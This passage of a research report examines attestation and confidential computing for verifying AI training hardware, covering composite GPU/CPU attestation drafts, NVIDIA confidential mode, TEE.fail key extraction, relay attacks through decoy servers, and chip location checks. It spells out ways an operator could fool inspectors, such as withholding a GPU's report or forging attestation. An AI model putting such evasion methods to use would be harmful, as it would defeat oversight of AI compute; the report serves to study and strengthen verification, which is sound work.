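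Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the lead attester's signature doesn't show that the collection was complete or the labels correct. They leave both to a "platform composition endorsement", a trusted description of what the server should contain, which another document would specify. The draft also doesn't establish which physical slot a device occupies, so genuine evidence could still come from another machine.

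The design also has a practical problem with NVIDIA's current network cards. NVIDIA documents them as using SPDM 1.1, in which the card's signature on its measurements doesn't cover the earlier negotiation over versions and algorithms. Sun and colleagues say that anyone who needs the negotiation protected must require version 1.2 or later. A verifier that follows this rule would reject the example server's card as documented, even if its firmware were sound.

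*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes the result that a verifier issues. This individual draft from July, by authors at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, covers TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A customer releases a secret, such as a decryption key, only if every component in the result is trustworthy and tied to the others. The draft excludes partial trust by design.

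They also assume that the machine doesn't change after the check. If someone plugs in another GPU while the server is running, the earlier result no longer describes the machine, so Kostal and colleagues say that the platform must block such changes. In Azure, Microsoft is responsible for blocking them, and customers can hold it accountable. In the governance example, the operator, which is the party under inspection, would be responsible.

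The draft's format has an optional field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft doesn't specify how a verifier would establish that the answer is "true". It also assumes that no GPU shares the customer's confidential data over NVLink. That assumption fits a server whose GPUs work separately, but it rules out the example's training job, in which eight GPUs constantly exchange data to train one model.

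### Nine good reports and a missing network card

Suppose the inspecting party asks the example server for evidence. The CPU side and the eight GPUs return valid reports with the right nonce and approved firmware, but the network card returns nothing.

Under the token design of Sun and colleagues, the verifier's next step depends on where the network card's report was lost. If the collector dropped it after the lead attester signed the token, the token contains a hash with no matching evidence, and the verifier must reject the bundle. If the collector never reported the card to the lead attester, the token is consistent but describes a server with eight GPUs and no network card. The verifier would then need a list of expected parts to notice that the card is missing.

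The verdict then depends on the policy:

| Policy | Verdict | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Every report received must pass | Pass | Nine parts are genuine and started with approved firmware |
| Every part on an expected list must pass | Fail | The same, and an expected card is unaccounted for |
| The CPU side and eight GPUs must pass; the card is optional | Pass | The parts that do the computing are all accounted for |
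| Judge each guarantee by the parts it needs | Mixed | Some guarantees stand and others don't |

Intel's published sample policies are of the first kind. They check the overall result, and some then check every GPU in the request, but none sets an expected number of GPUs. A server with eight GPUs would satisfy them if it submitted seven good GPU reports and withheld the eighth. A customer who chose the hardware and wants to protect its own data has little reason to hide a GPU from itself, but an operator trying to hide computation has an obvious reason to hide one.

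An all-or-nothing rule also needs the list of expected parts. Kostal and colleagues currently prefer such a rule, which sets the overall status to the lowest status among the parts. If nine parts pass and another never reports, the server still passes, because the missing part has no status to lower the result. Their format also has no entry for network cards.

The expected list lets the verifier detect a problem but not identify its cause. The card may have stopped working, or a technician may have replaced it with a model that can't attest. The operator may also be hiding a card whose firmware would fail the check. The verifier can try again with a new nonce in case the fault was temporary. If the problem persists, the inspecting party needs maintenance records or a site visit.

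The last policy in the table seems the most sensible for governance, because the missing card matters more to some guarantees than others. Its absence barely weakens the record of the declared training job, but it breaks any guarantee that relies on the card's traffic counts or on a limit to how many servers can work together. However, this policy requires somebody to work out in advance which parts each guarantee depends on, and a single yes-or-no result can't convey those dependencies.

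A verifier can use a list of expected parts to detect when a listed part is missing, but not when an unlisted part never reports. If the operator installed a ninth GPU and left it out when collecting reports, all ten expected reports could still arrive and pass. For the claim that nothing else ran, this is a bigger problem than a network card that fails to report.

It also matters who writes the list. The labels belong to the platform's operator in the September draft, which leaves open who writes the composition endorsement. That is natural for a cloud company checking its own servers, but an inspecting party would want to write the list itself or compare it with the hardware when the operator installs the server.

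### Evidence for a whole rack

A single server is a small unit for AI training. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack that works as one machine and contains 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, network cards, and the switches that connect the GPUs. NVIDIA lists it as in full production and says its confidential computing covers the full rack. VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts every bus and lets customers verify its security cryptographically instead of relying on a cloud provider's contractual promises, as they did before.

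NVIDIA's own engineers have been more reserved. In the abstract of a June talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) call it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches "as a unified trusted system". They present NVIDIA's solution for confidential computing across several nodes, but they also list open problems, including inconsistent implementations, gaps in policy standards, and binding separate components together so that nobody can substitute or relay evidence.

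Some of what a rack needs is available. The processors, the network cards and the chip in the NVLink 6 switch can all sign their own evidence, and NVIDIA includes the switch chip in its attestation documents. Birkholz and colleagues describe several routers joined into one logical router, with one of them acting as lead attester for the rest. A rack could work the same way, with each server gathering evidence from its own parts and one server or controller collecting that evidence from all the servers. Deshpande (2026), in *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing (CC) Workloads*, notes that an existing IETF message wrapper can hold other wrappers, so the evidence could be nested to match this structure.

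Current attestation services are built for smaller machines. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so a 72-GPU rack would take nine requests and produce nine results. All nine could be correct without showing that the GPUs share a rack.

A policy that requires a report from every processor also fails compliant racks more often as the number of processors grows. If each of the 108 processors independently answers 99.9% of attestation requests, all of them would answer in only about 90% of checks (0.999¹⁰⁸). The policy would therefore fail a compliant rack about one time in ten, compared with one in a hundred if it required only ten reports. Retries would clear most of these failures, but the inspecting party would have to decide how many to allow before treating a missing response as a violation.

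Most of what is still missing concerns how the parts are arranged. A rack needs a trusted list of what it should contain, and someone has to update that list whenever a technician replaces a part. No standard for writing such a list is finished. The verifier's result has to describe how the parts fit together, and Deshpande says the IETF's current result formats would have to change to do this. Deshpande also asks who owns the policy for judging a machine with so many suppliers. Most importantly, the evidence has to show that the parts are connected to each other, and none of the 2026 drafts specifies how a verifier could check that.

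## How is trusted execution extended from a CPU to a GPU?

The connection between a server's CPU and GPU already has cryptographic protection. When a confidential virtual machine on the CPU starts using a GPU, the two agree on secret keys that a GPU swapped in later wouldn't have. This lets a tenant use a GPU without revealing its work to the host. It was not designed to support an operator's claim that only the declared job ran.

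### Why a GPU can't protect a workload alone

Software on the CPU loads the model and the data onto the GPU, supplies the programs the GPU runs and decides when each one starts. If the host's administrator controls this software, they can read the training data before it reaches the GPU or send the GPU a different program, and no protection inside the GPU would prevent either.

Protection has to start on the CPU, where the confidential virtual machine keeps its memory encrypted. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a hostile hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) could still put back an old page of encrypted memory or swap one page for another. AMD's processors therefore also check memory accesses and raise a fault when this happens.

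This protection ends at the edge of the CPU package. The memory chips, the PCIe link and every device attached to it are outside. That causes little trouble for a disk or a network card, which can store or carry encrypted data. But a GPU needs the plaintext to compute, as Zhongshu Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The data therefore has to be encrypted while it crosses the untrusted link, and the GPU has to decrypt it.

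Academic designs for confidential GPUs came before commercial ones. Graviton, from 2018, required changes to the GPU's command processor, and its designers could test it only by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. NVIDIA, which could change its own chips, released the first commercial confidential GPU in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's security assumptions. AMD's design assumes that a cloud company may attack through the hypervisor it runs, but will not physically attack the running hardware, even though attacks such as TEE.fail have shown that physical attacks are practical. The operator in the governance example both runs the hypervisor and has physical access to the hardware.

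### Starting an H100 in confidential mode

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its design but few details. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the rest by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from its closed software and comparing the results with patents.

The GPU starts with the chain of signature checks on its own processors. On some boards, a separate controller chip also checks the first security processor's firmware. The GPU driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, supplies the firmware for the GPU's main control processor. The driver leaves this firmware in ordinary memory, where the host could alter it, so the first security processor copies it before checking its signature. SEC2, the processor that appears to produce the attestation reports, starts last. This order comes from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post, and Gu and colleagues couldn't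 observe some of the steps because they happen inside the chip.

The driver and the control processor also agree on a master secret through SPDM, the protocol that servers use to collect attestation reports. They derive 44 keys from it: six for the control processor, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of GPU memory. Each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys, because the driver and ordinary programs each use one key for incoming data and another for outgoing data. Both ends keep a running count of messages, so if an attacker records an encrypted message and sends it again, the count is wrong and decryption fails.

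The next protection is a firewall. In ordinary mode, the host's administrator can read and change the GPU's memory and its registers, which are small fields that hold settings and status. In confidential mode, the firewall hides most registers from the host and blocks access to the protected region of GPU memory where the job runs.

To measure the difference, Gu and colleagues read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, or about 4.2 million reads in each mode. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 fields. NVIDIA doesn't document what those fields do, and Gu and colleagues want it to explain why they need to stay visible. The scan tested only whether the host could read registers, not whether it can still change any of them, which is probably more important for an inspecting party.

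The GPU then has to attest. Software in the confidential virtual machine fetches the GPU's certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case the driver is compromised. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurement records, and the software compares them with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. If they match, the user can mark the GPU as ready. GPU programs can run only after this step, according to the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

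This check protects a tenant from a fake or altered GPU. In the governance example, the operator would check its own GPU and decide whether to proceed, so the inspecting party would need to receive and judge the evidence separately.

After attestation, the job's code and data can cross the PCIe link. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and copies it into a staging buffer, an area of memory that the GPU and the host can both read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way. Once a computing engine has used the protected region, the GPU blocks that engine from accessing memory outside the region.

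### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues then tested whether an attacker who controls the host could learn or change anything as data crosses the link. Their server resembled the example, with two AMD CPUs and eight H100s. Its software supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, so they tested a single GPU. They identified six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU:

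| Path | What it carries | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Management commands and replies | Contents encrypted; headers and queue positions in plaintext |
| Driver memory transfers | Data that the driver reads or writes | Contents encrypted; timing reveals something about size |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Contents encrypted; the host can see when a new report arrives |
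| Unified memory | Data and commands for memory shared by CPU and GPU | Mostly encrypted; parts of the setup channel in plaintext |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed memory | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA | Training data, model weights and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The driver commands were among the most exposed. Gu and colleagues extracted the codes for 1,588 types of command from NVIDIA's developer software and used them to interpret the recorded traffic. An attacker on the host couldn't read a command's contents, but could follow the pattern of commands and perhaps make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some. The timing leak was smaller. Across 4,394 memory transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

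NVIDIA states in its white paper that the GPU must encrypt every request or response entering or leaving it, so the H100 didn't fully meet the company's standard. However, Gu and colleagues didn't recover model weights, forge an attestation report or get the GPU to run an unapproved program. SEC2 also checks signatures on its commands, which may stop altered ones even where the queue is exposed. Gu and colleagues describe the result as a partial loss of integrity.

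A tenant might worry that the pattern of commands reveals something about its model, while an inspecting party would worry more about a false record of the job. Skipped or repeated commands could conceivably contribute to a false record, but the study doesn't demonstrate this.

The CUDA path is a bigger gap in the evidence. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and this path carries nearly everything that matters in a training job. Gu and colleagues could see which keys the software requested but not exactly how it used them, and they could only infer which data it should encrypt. To learn more, an inspecting party would have to rely on NVIDIA or get permission to examine the code.

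Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They attribute the leaks to older GPU software that doesn't meet the stricter requirements of confidential mode and that NVIDIA has to update one component at a time. For example, newer drivers have separate keys for memory scrubbing, but SEC2 can only decrypt, so the signals it sends back are still unprotected.

### Admitting the GPU to the trusted environment

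A newer approach removes the staging buffer. Under the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a confidential virtual machine can admit a device to its trusted environment, and the device can then access the virtual machine's private memory directly. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts traffic on the PCIe link in hardware. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

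In the process Gu and colleagues describe, the host first requests evidence from a security manager inside the GPU. A trusted security manager on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and measurements against its policies, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the IOMMU, a circuit that controls which memory each device can reach, lets the GPU access the virtual machine's private memory. In Intel's version, the trusted TDX module manages this access. In AMD's, the IOMMU keeps a table of each device's security attributes.

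This removes the extra copying and the software encryption. Programmers also no longer have to decide which data to encrypt, a decision that Gu and colleagues say increases the risk of leaving something unprotected. The link encryption covers control messages as well as data.

However, letting a GPU access a virtual machine's private memory enlarges the trusted computing base. With a staging buffer, a malicious GPU can reach only the memory pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared, which Nertney and Mandakolathur list as a protection for the virtual machine. Once the GPU is admitted to private memory as well, the virtual machine's safety also depends on the GPU's firmware, its security manager and the controls on its access.

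In the example, the program that logs the server's jobs would keep its log in private memory. If the operator found a flaw in one GPU's firmware, it could in principle use that GPU to change the log. With a staging buffer, the operator would need some other way into the virtual machine. The newer design therefore keeps the host out better but depends more on each device the virtual machine lets in.

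The CPU and the GPU both have to support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them has to pass the encrypted traffic through. In August 2025, NVIDIA's white paper listed TDISP as an option for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Linux gained initial software support for link encryption and device authentication only in version 6.19, in February 2026. In June, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reported that the necessary hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for its combination of Intel CPUs and Blackwell GPUs.

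### Eight GPUs and the cost of encryption

The example's training job also needs its eight GPUs to exchange data. NVIDIA's solution for Hopper, called Protected PCIe, assigns all eight to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic among the GPUs unencrypted to keep it fast. Someone with access to those links or their switches could read or tamper with the traffic.

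Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Gu and colleagues explain that each pair of GPUs needs keys for this, because one GPU can't read another's protected region. Eight GPUs therefore need keys for 28 pairs.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid, from the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with the CPU and GPU protections on and then off. The GPUs did arithmetic about as fast in both cases, and nearly all of the slowdown from the protections came from communication.

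Part of the slowdown in confidential mode comes from submitting work to the GPU. Each submission takes about 12 microseconds longer, or about 31 microseconds longer when all eight GPUs are in use. In one test, each step of text generation with a language model required about 185 submissions. At 12 microseconds each, that adds 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling many submissions into one.

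The slowdown from encrypting NVLink is harder to reduce. Direct copies between GPUs lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth. The paper reports a 10% loss for all-reduce, an operation in which GPUs combine their results, but the speeds it lists fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of about 16%.

The effect on whole jobs varied widely:

| Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% lower throughput |
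| Running a different model on one GPU, patched software | Typically under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit arithmetic | 24% more time per step |

NVIDIA's own tests gave similar results for running models. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a post by the company, reports throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on the HGX B300, a newer Blackwell system. The post advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of its fourteen throughput measurements reached that level.

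Training matters more for the operator's claim. If each step takes 13% longer, a 30-day run takes about 34 days. An operator would notice the delay, but it doesn't seem prohibitive if a treaty or a license depends on the claim.

However, that figure is for a single server, and frontier training runs use many. In confidential mode, GPUs in different servers can't exchange data directly through their network cards. The data has to go from one GPU to its CPU, then to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU. Each transfer between a CPU and a GPU uses the encrypted PCIe path, which reached only about 10 gigabytes per second in the benchmark. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this longer route would slow training.

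TDISP could remove the detour if it covered both the GPUs and the network cards. The network cards would then need access to protected data, so they would also become part of the trusted computing base.

### Protection for a whole rack

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 increases the number of GPUs that can be protected together from eight to 72. NVIDIA describes the rack as a single security domain covering the GPUs' execution, memory and registers, along with the CPUs and the connections. NVIDIA says the rack performs nearly as well as it would without encryption, but the measurements above come from servers with no more than eight GPUs.

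A rack-sized domain would let a fairly large job run without the slow detour between servers, but it would be too small for a frontier training run. A run on 10,000 GPUs would need 139 of these racks, and traffic between them would still need its own protection.

On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which extends confidential computing from virtual machines to whole servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The option is for developers of frontier models who use dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. NVIDIA says the developer operates and verifies the environment itself, while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary.

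This suits a developer worried about model theft, but it has a drawback for governance, because a cloud provider is one of the few outsiders who can notice what a developer's servers are doing.

### Secrecy for tenants and records for inspectors

Nertney and Mandakolathur list NVIDIA's goals for confidential computing, which are to prevent the host from reading or altering a tenant's code and data, and to prevent basic physical attacks, such as attaching a probe to the PCIe link, from exposing them. An inspecting party needs a complete record of what the GPUs did and assurance that the operator can't switch off the recording. NVIDIA's goals include neither, and keeping the tenant's code and data secret makes the record harder to get.

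Full confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to work out what a tenant is running. Some governance proposals would use these counters to meter computation. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the counters on but gives up part of the protection against leaks.

In confidential mode, cloud providers would also lose some of their ability to recognize AI training. Ansari describes classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy from power draw, network traffic, and readings of processor and memory activity. That accuracy applies to cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who try to evade them. A provider could still measure power and network traffic from outside, but it would probably lose the readings from inside the GPU, because NVIDIA limits the remaining management channels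 to basic information about the card's health.

The tenant could choose to share more. In a reference architecture from NVIDIA, the owner of the data controls which telemetry the system collects. That makes sense when a hospital rents a server, but in the governance example the operator owns the data, so the party being inspected would decide what the inspector sees.

The operator can also leave confidential mode off. In the cloud, a model's owner can prevent this by withholding the decryption key until the server passes attestation, since the host otherwise has only an encrypted file. But the operator in the example already has its own model and data, so it loses nothing by running its GPUs in ordinary mode. To make confidential mode compulsory, the inspecting party would need to control something the GPUs can't run without, such as the renewable licenses in Petrie's off-switch proposal.

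The protection against alteration could still help with governance. If the inspecting party approved a virtual machine that logs every job, the encryption and memory checks would make it hard for the host to change the log while the virtual machine was running. But the log would cover only the hours when that virtual machine was in use.

Suppose the log accounts for 700 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month for eight GPUs. The missing 20 hours amount to 160 GPU-hours, which the operator may have used for maintenance or for an undeclared training job. The confidential-computing evidence from the other 700 hours would be the same either way.

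## How can genuine evidence come from the wrong machine?

A valid signature on an attestation report shows that a genuine device produced the report, but not that it was the device the inspecting party asked about. An operator could exploit this with a relay attack, in which one server forwards its attestation requests to another and returns the answers as its own.

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) described the problem for ordinary computers with a TPM. A user who suspects malware asks the computer's TPM for a report on its software. The malware forwards the request to the attacker's own computer, which has a genuine TPM and clean software. The user gets a correct report on the attacker's computer and mistakes it for a report on their own. Parno called this a cuckoo attack and used a formal model to look for solutions, but found no fully satisfying way to put any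 of them into practice.

The same trick could work with the example server. Suppose the operator wants to use that server for an undeclared training run. The operator sets up a second server of the same model in another building, runs the approved software and the declared job there, and forwards every request for a report to it. The second server returns ten good reports, all signed and containing the inspecting party's latest nonce. A list of expected parts doesn't help if it gives only models and quantities, because the second server has the same parts. The operator has to pay for the decoy, but one decoy could answer for many servers unless the inspecting party records the identity in each report and notices that the same ten devices answer every time.

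### TEE.fail

An operator may be able to pass attestation without a complete decoy. In *TEE.fail* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation check using a GPU report from a different computer, while their own workload ran with no protection.

Chuang and colleagues attacked the server at the board level, using equipment that observes traffic between the CPU and its memory. A 2020 paper had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from secondhand parts that a hobbyist could buy. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Their attack, TEE.fail, works on DDR5, so it can target the latest confidential virtual machines.

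Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's own system rated "UpToDate", so accepting only fully patched machines would not have helped. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report stating that software is running inside a TEE when it isn't. The forged report can come from any computer, even one with another company's CPU. The researchers also recovered signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest servers, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks of this kind.

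Chuang and colleagues also tested services that people use, including BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system. BuilderNet relies on Intel's technology so that users don't have to trust whoever runs the servers. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. The operator in the governance example would have the same physical access.

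Nobody has repaired the underlying weakness. When Intel moved this technology from PCs to servers, it gave up some memory protections to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in existing CPUs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, lists three recent generations of Xeon server processors and treats such physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud, which does not help an inspecting party checking the operator.

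The NVIDIA result is particularly relevant to composite attestation because the researchers didn't have to break the GPU. Its report was genuine and described its firmware accurately. But the news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's H100, H200, B100 and B200 GPUs don't tie their reports to a particular virtual machine. The verifier therefore relied on the CPU's evidence to establish which GPU the workload was using. Once the researchers could forge that evidence, nothing in the GPU's report contradicted it. Better firmware checks on the GPU would have made no difference, because they would not have tied its report to the CPU's.

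### Nonces, session keys and lists of processors

A nonce rules out old reports but not a live relay, because one server can forward the nonce to another, which signs it.

A stronger method puts a key for the current encrypted connection inside the report. Attestation reports have a field that software can fill with any data, and attested TLS designs use it to show that the connection ends inside the machine that produced the report. A server in the middle can then forward the encrypted messages but can't read or alter them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that this protection depends on what the field contains. If it contains only a nonce, an attacker can copy it into a second connection and read both sides. If it contains something specific to the session, such as the server's certificate, the attacker also needs a private key from inside the protected machine.

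Even then, an attacker may be able to steer the connection to another machine running identical software. This might not matter to a tenant if both machines are equally safe, but it matters to the inspecting party, which wants to know what one particular server did.

A GPU's report could similarly include a key that the GPU shares with its confidential virtual machine. This would make it harder to use a report from another computer's GPU. It wouldn't help against an operator that had stolen a CPU's attestation key, because the operator could forge a CPU report that named any GPU session.

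To identify a server, the verifier needs a list of known processors. Intel, AMD and Arm all give each CPU a unique identifier, which appears either in the attestation report or in the vendor's certificate. In Sakurai's design, an organization signs a certificate for the identifier of every CPU it manages. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual and then looks for a matching certificate. In tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. An attacker can't pass it with an attestation key stolen from some other machine, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to the CPU it came from.

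Several schemes work along these lines:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD, which certifies a signing key for a registered cloud company | AMD processors only; intended for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, who signs a certificate for the machine's identifier | Intel processors only |
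| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A group of organizations that keeps a shared registry | Expensive checks at registration; a majority must approve additions |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that issues its own certificates | The verifier must trust that organization's physical security |

The limitation in the last row is the most serious for governance. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's machines, but the operator of the example server has that access. The operator could extract the server's own attestation key and use it to sign false reports under an identifier on the list.

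If the inspecting party, rather than the operator, wrote the list when the operator installed the hardware, the decoy server would fail because its identifiers wouldn't match. But a matching identifier wouldn't show that nobody had tampered with the server, or that it was still in the same building. These schemes identify CPUs, so the inspecting party would also need a list of GPUs and some way of showing that they were attached to the listed CPUs.

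### Proof of Cloud, step by step

Another option is to add a root of trust that belongs to the facility. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a design that combines the CPU vendor's attestation with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. (The Proof of Cloud Alliance's registry is a separate project, although it can use this design as one of its checks.)

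The strongest version is for a customer that rents a whole physical server and installs its own host software, which the verifier has no reason to trust. It works as follows:

1. As the server starts, it records measurements of its firmware and host operating system in the physical TPM. An Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology adds measurements of the hypervisor and of the program that supplies virtual TPMs to virtual machines.
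2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the measurements match the approved host software. The physical TPM signs a hash of this key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts the same hash in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier checks that both sets of evidence are fresh and correctly signed, that the hashes match, that the measurements agree, and that the TPM's certificate leads back to the cloud provider.

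An attacker could run the virtual machine on a server at home and forward only the TPM requests to a server in the cloud, which Rezabek and colleagues call a "mix-and-match" attack. If the virtual machine's report contains the hash of a local key, the report won't match the cloud TPM's reply. If the attacker modifies the cloud server's host software to help with the deception, the measurements change and the cloud server's signing key stops working.

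Matching measurements aren't enough to identify a server, since two servers with the same software produce the same values. Rezabek and colleagues identify the server by the TPM's certificate and the CPU's unique identifier. They proved that, under their assumptions, their design is as secure as an ideal TEE that can attest to its own location, even if the attacker controls all the host software.

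Those assumptions include a physically honest provider, meaning that the attacker can't open the server, tamper with the TPM or extract keys from the CPU. Someone with a key stolen from a CPU elsewhere could in principle sign a report containing the required hash, and the verifier would have to notice that the CPU's identifier didn't belong to the provider. So the design seems safest when the verifier also has a list of known processors. Rezabek and colleagues recommend combining the design with Intel's ownership endorsements for a different reason. An endorsement identifies who owns the hardware, but the owner could still run a malicious hypervisor on it.

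The verifier also has to trust that the provider issues TPM certificates honestly, receives machines that weren't compromised in transit, and erases sensitive keys when hardware leaves the building. More commonly, a customer rents only a virtual machine, and the provider runs the virtual TPM as well. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that the binding then depends more on the provider's integrity than on the hardware.

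They justify this trust by arguing that a cloud company that attacked its own servers would probably lose far more in reputation and future business than it gained. That is plausible for a company with thousands of customers and no stake in any one workload, but not for an operator that owns the data center and wants to hide a training run, because that operator would be certifying itself. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that another trusted authority could certify hardware on a customer's premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. Using the design for governance would require such an authority.

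The design also has some practical gaps. The prototype ran on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's technology lacks the registers for recording measurements after launch, and the design ties the CPU's evidence to a TPM but doesn't cover GPUs. Sakurai objects that TPMs have had security flaws and that collecting their evidence is slow, taking about 550 milliseconds for a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one. The delay hardly matters for a training run that lasts a month, but the security flaws that a TPM could add might matter.

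### What a signal's travel time can show

The methods so far tie evidence to a machine or to an organization. A location check ties it to a place, and the main proposal uses the speed of light. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a challenge to the chip, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Since nothing travels faster than light,

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

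Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after a 4-millisecond round trip, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, which rules out China. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 kilometers. That range includes part of southern China, but the chip could also be nearby on a slow connection. As a researcher explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the method can show that a chip is no farther away than it should be, but it doesn't give an exact location.

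The operator can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. Timing has an advantage over a nonce because relaying takes time. If a computer in Singapore forwarded the challenge to a chip in China, the extra distance would lengthen the round trip. Satellite positioning lacks this protection. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that attackers can fake GPS signals, and that the signals often can't get through a data center's walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an introductory think-tank report, judged timing the most promising approach. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that others have since demonstrated it on H100s.

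Timing is much too coarse to show that a chip is in the declared building. Moving the chip one kilometer changes the round trip by about 7 millionths of a second, and ordinary network delays vary by more than that. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also makes it seem farther away. So the method can help show whether a chip is in the wrong country, but it would probably not detect the example operator's decoy if the decoy was across town.

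Timing how quickly a chip answers a landmark, a server at a known location, locates the chip's key and not necessarily the chip. If somebody extracts the key, a small computer near the landmark can use it to answer on time while the chip is anywhere in the world. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* therefore proposes identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics. Their prototype recognized individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

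Even a correct location may be of limited use to a regulator. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means something only in context. The point about context is fair, because a company in China can rent time on a GPU in another country, and a location check on that GPU would find nothing wrong.

CSET compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It preferred timing signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It ranked video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail chips in for examination below that combination. It expects the main benefits to be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers, a more modest aim than proving where every chip is.

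CSET also recommends that one body keep track of every chip's intended location, even as the chip changes hands, so that responsibility doesn't get lost between sellers. A certified third party would run the landmark servers to avoid a conflict of interest, since a company selling the chips might prefer not to find out that some had gone missing.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is the bill most likely to put location checks into US law. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the May 2025 version would also have required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

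Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three kinds of check that the current draft allows: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies (statements about where their chips are, not signed reports from devices), and location signals from the chips. These checks tie chips to places in very different ways. An inspector can match a serial number to a building on the day of the visit. A company's attestation is only as reliable as the company. A location signal ties a chip's key to a region, and the landmark can repeat the check as often as needed.

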